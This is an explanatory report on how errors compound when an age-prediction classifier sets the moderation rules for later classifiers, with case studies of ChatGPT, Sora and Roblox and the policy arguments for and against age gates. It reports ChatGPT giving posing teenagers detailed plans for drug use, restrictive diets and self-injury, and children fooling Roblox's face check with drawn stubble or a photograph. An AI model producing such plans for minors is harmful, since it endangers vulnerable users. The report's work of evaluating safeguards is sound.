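# How errors compound when one safety classifier sets the rules for another

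## Classifiers that set the rules for other classifiers

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a piece of content, such as a message, photograph or video, breaks a rule. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social feeds rely on these models because there is far too much content for human reviewers to check. In some products, one classifier's output also determines how a second classifier works. In the best-documented case, one model estimates whether a person is under 18, and a second model moderates content more or less strictly depending on that estimate.

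The first model is the *gate*, whose output determines which rules apply. The second is the *downstream classifier*, which classifies content under those rules. Together with any route of appeal, they make up the *cascade*. A cascade can reach a wrong decision even when the downstream classifier makes no mistakes, because the gate may have selected the wrong rules.

### From a score to a decision

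Most safety classifiers output a number. OpenAI's moderation models return a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. In OpenAI's sample output, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. Whether to remove that frame depends on where it appears, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

A developer turns a classifier's scores into decisions by picking a threshold and acting on everything above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, explains this with a spam filter that gives two emails scores of 0.99 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does. Raising the threshold keeps more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but lets more spam into the inbox, and lowering it does the reverse. A better model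 reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it unless its scores completely separate spam from legitimate mail.

In a factory inspection study, *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026), a screening model processed 249 images of cloth, 20 of which showed a defect. It flagged all 20, but also flagged 113 of the 229 images of sound cloth.

The *base rate* is the share of cases that really are positive, here 20 out of 249, or 8%. *Recall* is the share of real positives that the model flags, here 20 out of 20, or 100%. The *false positive rate* is the share of real negatives that it flags, here 113 out of 229, or 49%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. The screener flagged 133 images and only 20 had a defect, so its precision was 15%.

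Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same screener, with the same recall and false positive rate, were used in a factory where only one image in a hundred shows a defect, its precision would drop to about 2%. Accuracy is also a poor guide when positives are rare. Google gives the example of a model that always answers "negative" when 1% of cases are positive, which makes it 99% accurate but useless. On the fabric images, a model that flagged nothing would be right 92% of the time, compared with 55% for the screener that found every defect.

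A fairer comparison measures each model's recall at the same false positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents an open model that scores logged chatbot conversations across 14 categories of harm. When allowed to flag at most 5% of safe items, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the next best models caught 66.1% and 65.7%. General reasoning models did much worse under this limit than their other results suggested, because their scores cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold changes little about what they flag. Such a model would make a poor downstream classifier in any cascade that adjusts strictness by moving the threshold.

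### Three kinds of chain

Engineers put classifiers in sequence for different reasons, and the effect of an early mistake depends on how the sequence works.

In a *filter chain*, any stage can block content on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a chain in ChatGPT's image generator. One check can refuse a request before generation starts, and a monitoring model can block the text and images going into the generator, as well as the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the separate layers of the previous version. In its tests, prompts written to provoke violations produced 685 images in the standard mode that an automated grader judged to break the rules. The prompt layer missed 156 of them and the image layer missed 87, but only 27 got past both. Extra stages reduce misses but add false alarms, because a harmless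 picture has to pass every check.

An *escalation chain* is meant to save money by running a cheap first stage on everything and a more expensive later stage only on what the first stage flagged. The fabric screener is the first stage of such a chain. Its 113 false alarms used computing time (the chain saved only 5.1% of the computation), but the second model could still clear them. A miss can't be corrected, because it never reaches a later stage. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured the tradeoff on 2,364 web pages, using a small model to screen for overlays (elements that cover part of a page). A lenient threshold kept 95% of the overlays but passed 89% of the pages to the second stage. A threshold strict enough to cut that share to 36% missed two in five overlays. The developers concluded that the expensive model should normally run on everything.

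Child-safety moderation uses escalation too. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a system in which a fast visual classifier checks every image, and a slower reasoning stage runs only if the classifier is uncertain or a text detector finds words in the image. If the classifier wrongly clears an image with no words in it, the reasoning stage doesn't run and can't correct the error.

In a *policy switch*, the gate changes the rules or the threshold that the downstream classifier applies, but doesn't block anything itself. People the gate classifies as adults get the *standard rules*, and those it classifies as under 18 get the *strict rules*.

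There are at least two ways to build the switch. One is to give the downstream classifier a different written policy. The classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) takes a plain-language question about a safety concern along with the content, so an operator can change the rules by changing the question. The other way is to keep one risk score and move the threshold. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator that scores content from 0 to 100, and suggested blocking content that scores at least 20 in a strict setting, 40 in a moderate one and 60 in a loose one.

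A gate's mistake changes the outcome only for items that score between the two thresholds. Suppose a service blocked items scoring above 20 for minors and above 60 for adults. It would block an item scoring 80 and allow an item scoring 10 whatever the gate decided, but it would block an item scoring 45 only if the gate classified the user as a minor.

Changing the rules can also change how well the downstream classifier performs. Ding and colleagues tested existing moderators on 4,000 items under strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, adjusting the open models' thresholds for each definition. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model from Alibaba, did best on user prompts under the strict definition. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 19.2% lower under the loose one. GPT-5, which received written instructions for each definition, varied by more than 8%. The definitions were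 based on the severity of the content, not on age, so these figures do not carry over directly to rules for teenagers, but they still give reason to doubt that a downstream classifier tested under the standard rules will do equally well under the strict ones.

| Chain | The first stage misses something | The first stage raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter chain | A later stage may still catch it | The chain blocks harmless content, and no later stage can restore it |
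| Escalation chain | No later stage sees it, so the miss is final | A later stage looks again and can clear it, at some cost |
| Policy switch (age gate) | The downstream classifier applies the standard rules to a minor, and content that only the strict rules forbid gets through | The downstream classifier applies the strict rules to an adult and blocks content that adults may have |

Products often combine these designs. A policy switch can sit in front of a filter chain, so a single output from the switch changes the strictness of several later checks.

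### Whose age the gate judges

An age gate can check the age of the person in a picture or the age of the account holder. These may be different people, as when a parent uploads a photograph of a child.

Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had both kinds of gate. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes additional moderation thresholds for users OpenAI believed might be under 18. When a classifier detected a potential minor in an uploaded image or video, anything the user generated from that upload faced even tighter thresholds. The original Sora already had an under-18 classifier for uploads. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) gives a broader description, in which images that include "kids and young-looking persons" would get even stricter moderation than other pictures of people.

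"Young-looking" describes appearance, so by OpenAI's wording the gate works as intended when it tightens the rules for a photograph of a 25-year-old who looks like a teenager. Measured against actual age, the same verdict is an error. Stating an error rate for such a gate therefore requires first deciding whether it is supposed to detect apparent age or actual age.

Sora is no longer available. The product ended on April 26, 2026, according to the same OpenAI page, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, lists September 24, 2026 as the shutdown date for the models and the developer interface. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back.

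In published tests for self-harm content, Sora 2's safety system blocked 99.7% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of benign ones. For violence and gore, it blocked 95.1% of unsafe videos and 3.0% of benign ones. The system card doesn't give separate figures for the stricter thresholds that applied to minors, so outsiders can't work out how much more the system blocked for young-looking adults who were held to those thresholds.

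For account holders, the example now in use is ChatGPT's age prediction, which guesses from behaviour and account data whether a user is under 18. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 with *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

### The four outcomes of an age gate

Whichever person it judges, the gate can be right or wrong about an adult and right or wrong about a minor.

| | Gate judges adult | Gate judges under 18 |
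|---|---|---|
| Person is an adult | Correct: standard rules | *Misplaced adult*: strict rules |
| Person is under 18 | *Missed minor*: standard rules | Correct: strict rules |

If the gate checks account holders, a missed minor is a young user who can see or create material that the service meant to keep from them, and that user is the one harmed. A gate that checks pictures can instead miss a child in a photograph while someone else is using the service. That child may have no account and may never learn that anyone made the video.

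The misplaced adult loses access to lawful material or features. When the gate classifies accounts, that adult may also have to provide a selfie or an identity document to regain access. When it classifies pictures, the error affects the user whose request fails and adults who look young, who cannot use their own image as freely as other adults can. On a service where few users are minors, misplaced adults can easily outnumber the minors whom the gate identifies correctly, for the same base-rate reason that most of the flagged cloth was sound.

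A company that counts appeals will probably learn very little about teenagers wrongly given adult settings, even if it learns a fair amount about adults wrongly given teen protections. An adult who runs into refusals has a reason to complain, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* tells adults how to verify their age and have the teen protections removed. A teenager with adult settings has much less reason to report the error. To correct it, the teenager has to verify their age personally, as OpenAI does not let a parent do it for them.

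Even when the gate's verdict is correct, the final result can be wrong, because the downstream classifier also makes errors. Two rates measure the errors of the whole cascade. The *leak rate* is the share of content the service should block for minors that gets through the cascade. The *over-block rate* is the share of content allowed to adults that the cascade blocks anyway. Both can differ a good deal from the gate's error rate.

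### Three views and what divides them

Some people argue that services should adjust their rules to a user's predicted age. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, but a single set of rules for everyone is always a poor fit for many people.

Opponents argue that an age guess should not set the rules at all, and parts of Sora worked without one. OpenAI aimed to keep the public feed within its under-18 policies whatever the viewer's age, and the developer interface allowed only content suitable for audiences under 18. This approach avoids misclassifying adults as minors only by applying the strict rules to every adult.

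Between these lies the view that a gate may set the rules if its error rates have certification behind them, and otherwise may not.

Much of the disagreement is over facts. If most content would be treated the same under either set of rules, the gate's errors rarely change the final decision, and the case for prediction is stronger. The case is weaker if the gate and the downstream classifier tend to fail on the same cases, such as when the downstream classifier misreads requests from the same teenagers the gate mistakes for adults. Another factual question is whose age the gate misjudges most often, and whether the rest of the cascade reduces or increases that disparity.

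The choice of rules for a person of uncertain age is harder to settle by measurement, because it depends on how many adults one would accept treating as minors to avoid treating one minor as an adult. Testing a whole cascade is also a practical problem, since separate error rates for the gate and the downstream classifier do not measure how often both are wrong on the same case.

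## The case for adjusting rules to predicted age

The companies that run age gates admit that the gates make mistakes. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the first public plan for ChatGPT's gate, OpenAI wrote that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". The companies argue that the alternatives are worse, because people misstate their age, no single set of rules suits both teenagers and adults, and a gate that is sometimes wrong still protects more people than no gate.

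### Why companies want a gate

Many services learn a user's age by asking for a date of birth, and a child can enter an earlier year to get an account. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 use sites and apps with a minimum age of 13, a figure that the gaming platform Roblox quoted in a letter to the regulator. Roblox's own age checks showed that its users were younger than their stated birthdates did, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Fewer than half of daily users had taken the check at that point, so part of the gap may come from who chose to take it.

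Even with reliable birthdates, a company would have to decide how far its rules for teenagers and adults should differ. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), writes that ChatGPT should flirt with an adult who asks for it and help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. It should do neither for a teenager, even as creative writing. A single rule for everyone would therefore either expose teenagers to such material or deny it to adults. Internally, OpenAI describes the adult half of this policy as "Treat our adult users like adults". For teenagers, the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

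A 2025 test provides some evidence of what teenagers could get from ChatGPT before the gate existed. Researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers, and ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). Much of that advice could harm an adult too, so the test supports better rules for everyone at least as much as it supports separate rules for teenagers.

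The gate also makes it easier to loosen the rules for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that when critics asked how OpenAI would keep the erotica from children, the company pointed to its planned age prediction system.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, has argued that teenagers will use AI either way and that the alternative to a protected version is a less safe one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. On this reasoning, age prediction is worth having even if it finds only some of the teenagers who gave a false birthdate, because those it finds are placed under safer rules. Prediction is also less demanding for adults than a universal document check, since those the model classifies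 correctly usually don't have to show a face or an ID. The system does, however, analyse how they use the service.

### How ChatGPT's gate works

A user who states an age between 13 and 17 gets the strict rules automatically. The prediction model therefore matters most for people who claimed to be adults.

For those accounts, the model combines several signals. At launch, OpenAI listed how long the account had existed, the times of day the person was active, usage patterns over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics the person talks about. A stated adult birthdate counts as evidence, but the other signals can outweigh it.

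If the model estimates that the account holder is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the strict rules. In January 2026 these reduced exposure to five kinds of content:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- role play with sexual, romantic or violent themes
- material that depicts self-harm
- anything that encourages body shaming, unhealthy diets or extreme ideals of beauty

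The age classifier changes which rules apply to an account. The account stays open, and the classifier doesn't block any requests itself. The next stage is broader than a single classifier, because OpenAI relies partly on separate safeguards in the product and partly on training ChatGPT to answer teenagers differently.

OpenAI applies the strict rules when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. This reduces the number of minors who are missed but puts more adults under the strict rules. The number of additional adults affected depends on how much doubt triggers those rules, a cutoff OpenAI has not published. Taken literally, the policy would put many new adult users under the strict rules at first, because a new account has almost no history for the model to use.

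An updated prediction may also move an account to the strict rules after months under the standard ones, and the user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Repeated prediction gives the gate more chances to find a minor it missed, but also more chances to misplace an adult. An error rate measured on a single day would therefore understate the share of adults whom the gate misplaces at some point during a year. OpenAI stops running predictions on an account once an adult verifies their age with a selfie or an ID.

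### From age prediction to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI started the rollout on its consumer plans on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the EU within weeks. Some adults soon came under the strict rules. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who worried that they would have to give up their privacy to have those rules lifted.

On August 18, OpenAI turned the strict rules into a separate product. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot for users who say they are 13 to 17 and for anyone the system estimates is under 18. They don't need a new account. The chatbot is supposed to avoid romantic language, discourage users from depending on it emotionally, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can receive alerts about possible eating disorders, as well as the existing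 alerts for other high-risk situations.

Much of the new product has little to do with harmful content. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can steer them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. ChatGPT also reminds them to take breaks. An adult misclassified as a teenager now gets these features too, so a 20-year-old university student who asks for a quick answer could get a tutorial. However, OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts.

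At the August launch, OpenAI had still not said how accurate age prediction was in testing. The Next Web noted that it also had not disclosed how many under-18s the system catches or how many of them get back out of the teen experience. In March, The Decoder had relayed a report that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults and that OpenAI had postponed its adult mode.

OpenAI's system cards include results from tests of how its models handle sensitive requests under its teen standards. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. They measure only the step after age prediction, so a good result does not help a teenager whom the age classifier has judged to be an adult.

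### Roblox's age checks

Roblox, where children and adults play games together, uses an age check to decide who may talk to whom. In November 2025, Roblox announced that anyone who wants to chat must first pass this check (Roblox, 2025). Software from Persona, which also verifies ages for OpenAI, estimates the user's age from camera images of their face. Users aged 13 or older can show an ID instead. Roblox then assigns each user to one of six age groups: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, or 21 and over.

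The group limits whom a person can chat with inside a game. Roblox's letter to Ofcom sets out the limits, which do not apply to "trusted friends":

| Age according to the check | Who the person may chat with in a game |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody by default; users under 13 if a parent allows it |
| 9–12 | Users under 16 |
| 13–15 | Users aged 9 to 17 |
| 16–17 | Users aged 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Users aged 16 and over |

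Roblox also uses age to filter text. It strictly filters all chat between users under 13, blocking inappropriate content and personal information, and filters other chat according to the users' ages and the type of connection between them. The same age estimate therefore determines both whether two people can talk and how strictly Roblox filters their messages.

Mistaking an adult for a teenager is more dangerous on Roblox than on ChatGPT, where it mainly inconveniences the adult. An adult whom Roblox mistakes for a 14-year-old gains access to children as young as 9. Placing people of doubtful age in a younger group would therefore endanger the children already in it. The cautious choice is to allow no chat at all, as Roblox does for people who haven't taken the age check.

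Roblox has published one accuracy figure for its age estimation models. *A New Era of Safety* (2026) reports a *mean absolute error* of 1.4 years for users under 18, in tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body. This is the average gap between estimated and true age, whether the estimate was too high or too low. It doesn't show how often the models put people in the wrong age group. An overestimate of 1.4 years would move any 15-year-old into the 16–17 group, where adults of up to 24 could chat with them. The figure also leaves out adults, so it doesn't show how often the models mistake them for children.

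The check became a worldwide requirement in January 2026, and reports of errors followed within a week. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* describes several of them, partly from an investigation by Wired. The system placed a 23-year-old in the 16–17 group and an 18-year-old in the 13–15 group. It classified a child who drew wrinkles and stubble on his face as 21 or over, and another child as an adult after the child held up a photograph of Kurt Cobain. Some parents took the check for their children, which put the children in the oldest group. A mother contacted e-Enfance, a French child-protection helpline, after the system judged her son to be an adult. The error had bypassed her parental controls, and according to the helpline she could not reverse it.

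These are individual cases and don't establish an error rate, but they show that the cascade can fail even when the age estimation software is accurate, since it may have judged the parent's face correctly and assigned the result to the child's account. The check also burdened people it never misjudged. One developer shared a graph in which the share of players using chat fell from around 90% to 36.5%.

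Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, rejected the suggestion that the technology wasn't working. He told Engadget that tens of millions of users had completed the check, and that expecting a flawless system overnight ignored the scale of the task. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Roblox had acknowledged before the launch that some people fall "well outside of a traditional bell curve" and would need to correct their result with an ID or through a parent.

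Roblox also changed the system, and its *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) describes a one-time reset for adults and a one-time correction that parents can make for a child. Roblox also looks for users whose behaviour doesn't fit their recorded age, such as someone who passed the check as a young child but plays like a teenager or an adult, and requires them to take another check. By the end of January, about 65 million of its 144 million daily users (45%) had completed the check. Even a 1% error rate would put about 650,000 of them in the wrong group.

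It is still unclear whether the checks have made children safer overall. When Ofcom asked about results, Roblox said it was still assessing the overall impact. In June it added account tiers with different content and communication settings for younger users (Bonk, 2026, *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally*). Two months later, Australia's online safety regulator found that Roblox still allowed adults to contact children (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). A wrong age estimate can lead to such contact, but so can a borrowed account or a feature that the age groups don't cover.

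### What the gate has to achieve

Supporters of age prediction already expect errors, so examples of errors don't refute their case. Supporters do need to show that the gate lowers total harm, including the harm from its own mistakes. Whether it does depends on what the company would do without a gate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people all gave adult birthdates and 100 of them are minors. The gate catches 80 of the minors and misses 20, and it misplaces 90 of the 900 adults. Let *h* be the harm to a minor from having the standard rules, and *c* the cost to an adult of having the strict ones. If the strict rules protect minors fully, the total harm is:

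- standard rules for everyone: 100*h*
- strict rules for everyone: 900*c*
- the gate: 20*h* + 90*c*

The gate does better than standard rules for everyone if *h* is more than about 1.1 times *c*, and better than strict rules for everyone if *h* is less than about 40 times *c*. Someone who thinks that exposing one minor is ten times as bad as restricting one adult should therefore prefer the gate to either single set of rules, even though it wrongly restricts more adults than it correctly restricts minors. This wide range is probably the best argument for deploying an imperfect gate.

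The result depends on the strict rules working. If they prevented only half the harm to the minors the gate catches, *h* would have to be more than about 2.3 times *c* for the gate to work better than applying standard rules to everyone. This is a concern for ChatGPT because the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

The calculation also assumes that the standard rules stay the same after the company adds the gate. A company that trusts its gate may loosen those rules, as OpenAI planned to do with erotica. Every minor the gate misses would then face more harm than before. In the example, if the looser rules were five times as harmful to a minor, the 20 missed minors would suffer as much harm in total as all 100 did without the gate. A company that uses age prediction to give adults more freedom therefore needs a more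 accurate gate than a company that only uses it to add protections for teenagers.

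## The case against letting an age guess set the rules

Privacy and civil-liberties groups object that, with age gates like ChatGPT's, an adult may lose access to lawful material and have to show their face or an ID to get it back. Child-safety groups object that these gates miss too many teenagers, give parents false confidence and let a company loosen its rules for everyone it judges to be an adult. Some child-safety critics would accept much stricter age checks, which the privacy critics strongly oppose.

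### The privacy objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposes all laws that make websites verify ages. EFF's *Condensed Age Verification Resource Guide* (2026) argues that these laws create "harmful censorship and surveillance regimes" that endanger adults and young people alike. To keep minors away from some content, a site has to check everyone, so adults must give up personal information to reach material they have a right to see. Some adults can't pass the check at all. EFF's examples are undocumented immigrants, homeless people, and people who lack valid documents for more ordinary reasons.

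EFF's case against mandates applies only in part to ChatGPT's age gate, because no law requires the gate to work as it does and adults it classifies correctly usually don't have to show ID. The case applies most clearly to adults the model mistakes for teenagers. A novelist misclassified this way loses help with a violent or sexual scene that the company considers acceptable for adults, and has to send a selfie or an ID to Persona to get it back. Adults who don't want a model estimating their age have to do the same.

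EFF argues that most people asked for a face scan can't tell how well the operator protects their data, so many will refuse and go without the content. Those people never file an appeal, so a company that counts successful appeals will underestimate how many adults it has wrongly classified as minors.

TechRadar reported that adults had started complaining about ChatGPT's teen mode a couple of months before the January 2026 rollout, while OpenAI was still testing age prediction. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. These complaints are good evidence that age prediction misclassifies some adults as teens and that some would rather leave than appeal. They aren't a reliable guide to how often this happens, because annoyed users are the most likely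 to post, and OpenAI hasn't published a count.

OpenAI's answer is mostly about how it handles the data. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI never receives the image. However, Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age prediction, not just a yes or no, and OpenAI stores it.

Security researchers have raised similar concerns about age checks in general, in a joint statement signed by more than 400 academics. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, replied that the statement judged the whole field by its worst designs, namely centralised systems that rely heavily on identity documents (AVPA, 2026). ChatGPT's appeal route gives some support to this reply, since OpenAI never sees the user's identity document. But users have to trust Persona to delete it, and a better design doesn't help someone who has no valid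 ID and whose selfie gives the wrong result.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues that age checks are a poor way to protect children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states and argues that many copy failed ideas from social media, including age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose thinks these measures cut children off from useful tools without addressing particular risks, and at the very least inconvenience adults. ITIF still supports regulation. Ambrose cites child suicides and the radicalisation of young people as reasons to regulate, and wants rules that target specific harms, for example by governing how a chatbot responds to a child who talks about suicide.

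The public seems more willing than these critics to accept age checks. In February 2026, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, released a survey in which more than half of adults supported age verification for AI. *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026) also found concerns about privacy, data security and whether the checks work. We can't infer from support for age verification in general how people would react to a model that mistook them for a child.

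### The false-confidence objection

Child-safety critics worry that parents who believe ChatGPT recognises teenagers may supervise their children less closely. If a child gives an adult birthdate and the gate doesn't detect that the user is a minor, the child has neither the strict rules nor the closer supervision, and may be worse off than if the company had never promised to recognise teenagers.

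*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, warns that the product could give parents "false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work". In the institute's tests, ChatGPT kept accounts registered as adult under the standard rules even after the testers said they were 13. Its replies acknowledged the age, so a parent who read one could reasonably assume the teen protections were on. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, puts part of the blame on how OpenAI markets the product.

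These tests of ChatGPT's behaviour show that a parent's confidence would often be misplaced. They did not measure what parents do, so the claim that parents relax their supervision is plausible but still a guess.

Parents also have little information to go on. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, complained in August that OpenAI had not published the error rates. Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected that nothing holds the company accountable if the protections fail. He said its earlier restrictions on suicide, violence and drug content had either failed or eroded over time. Both spoke to Engadget for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

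The other worry is that the company itself will become overconfident, because the gate also makes an adult mode possible, as *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* points out. When Altman announced the erotica plan, he also made a much broader promise, writing that the company would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", as Tangermann quotes him in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*.

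Looser rules and weaker supervision would compound each other. In the invented example with 100 minors, a fivefold increase in harm to the minors the gate missed cancelled the gate's benefit to minors as a group. Looser rules wouldn't have to cause that whole increase. If they made ChatGPT 2.5 times as harmful to a minor, and weaker supervision doubled that harm, the increase would still be fivefold.

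### Where the 12% figure comes from

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age gate had judged minors to be adults about 12% of the time. This is the best-known figure about the gate, and other outlets repeated it with small but important differences.

Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* is the most careful of these accounts, reporting that the system was "at one point" misidentifying underage users as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* uses "at times" instead. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* doesn't qualify the figure this way, and Tangermann attributes it to inside sources. The figure therefore probably describes one or more internal measurements from before mid-March, and the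 model may have improved or worsened since. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

It isn't clear whom OpenAI tested or how it knew their real ages. If the sample consisted of teenagers who had given their true birthdates, it left out the people the gate is supposed to find. A false adult birthdate counts as evidence that someone is an adult, so the gate may well miss more than 12% of the teenagers who lie. The result would also depend on how many of the minors were 17 rather than 13, and on how much account history the model had.

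The accounts of the Journal's report also omit how many adults the gate misclassified in the same test. Without error rates for both adults and minors, it's hard to tell whether 12% reflects a weak model or a lenient threshold.

Engadget put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, and concluded that millions of minors could reach erotic chats. Applying the 12% miss rate to all of them gives 12 million, but this is too simple because teenagers who state their real age automatically get the strict rules. If a quarter of the 100 million had given adult birthdates (an invented share), a 12% miss rate would leave 3 million under the standard rules, and a 40% miss rate would leave 10 million.

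A second figure appeared later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of about 10% in internal testing and says this means the system could misclassify one user in ten. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives a rate "exceeding 10%". Both may be loose versions of the 12% figure, but read literally, they are error rates across all users, which is a different measure. For example, if one user in ten were a minor, a gate that classified everyone as an adult would also have an error rate of 10%.

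### What happened to adult mode

OpenAI first planned to release adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside experts. The council unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get in, but OpenAI went ahead with it.

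On March 9 OpenAI postponed the launch, saying that it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Futurism's *OpenAI cancels spicy chatbot*. The Journal's report followed, and according to Tangermann, OpenAI still hoped to launch a text-only version in a month or so. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company wanted to do long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment first, and said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". In August, Torney still described the feature as something OpenAI had not rolled out.

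This history supports the child-safety critics on one important point, because OpenAI did plan to loosen its rules for adults while its age gate was still failing to identify a substantial share of minors. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", which suggests checking each adult's age, but The Next Web reports that the plan relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks.

On the other hand, OpenAI didn't ignore the gate's errors, which were among the reasons the plan stalled. It's hard to say how much they mattered, because the company might have dropped the feature even with a perfect gate. The Next Web also reports that investors saw little commercial upside, employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission, and models produced illegal scenarios when engineers trained them on sexual content.

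### One protective default for everyone

The simplest way to avoid errors in guessing users' ages is to give everyone the same rules. Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI's teen version shows the company knows how to make a less harmful chatbot, and that it should offer that version to adults too. Elgan thinks the company has not done so because overuse and emotional attachment are profitable.

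Elgan cites OpenAI's warning, made when it released its GPT-4o model, that a chatbot that remembers personal details creates a risk of "over-reliance and dependence". Elgan also cites a study by OpenAI and MIT in which people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on them. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the association doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm. It also doesn't show that profit is the only possible motive.

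OpenAI says its motive is freedom for adults. Altman told critics of the erotica plan that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the treatment of R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). He said OpenAI would still prohibit content that harms others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently.

This reply is good for fiction and sexual content but much weaker for some of the other teen rules. An adult loses very little if ChatGPT never suggests that it is conscious, or sometimes reminds them to take a break. OpenAI could apply rules like these to everyone, which would protect the minors the age classifier misses and reduce the number of decisions it can get wrong.

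A company could also start everyone on the strict rules and let adults lift them by proving their age. But then every adult who wanted the standard rules would have to prove their age, not just those mistaken for minors, which would give privacy critics more to object to.

### Adults-only access

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version. Fowler also calls for limiting ChatGPT to people 18 and over until OpenAI can show that its protections work.

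OpenAI had already argued in July against adults-only access, which *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) compares to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet or search engines until they turned 18. The company reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Those categories cover most ordinary uses of a chatbot, so the figure shows that teenagers find ChatGPT useful but not that they learn more with it.

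An adults-only service would still need a way to keep teenagers out, and mistakes would have larger consequences. An adult mistaken for a teenager would lose the whole service instead of some of its content. Teenagers who now give their real age would have a reason to lie, and any who got through would have the standard rules. Fowler seems to recognise the enforcement problem, and says OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before granting access. The second option would introduce the checks that EFF opposes.

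### Parental controls and device flags

Ambrose would leave most of the decision to parents. Under ITIF's proposal, Congress would require phone and computer operating systems to offer an optional "child flag". A parent would turn it on when setting up the device, or later in its settings, and the device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the signal and block that content when they detect it. Parents would set the flag once per device, and chatbot companies would not have to collect any more personal information.

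A device flag set by a parent would still decide which rules apply, but it relies on the parent's statement instead of an age guess based on behaviour. Adults with unflagged devices would never have to prove their age, which answers most of the privacy objection. The flag would mainly miss minors whose parents never set it and those who use someone else's device.

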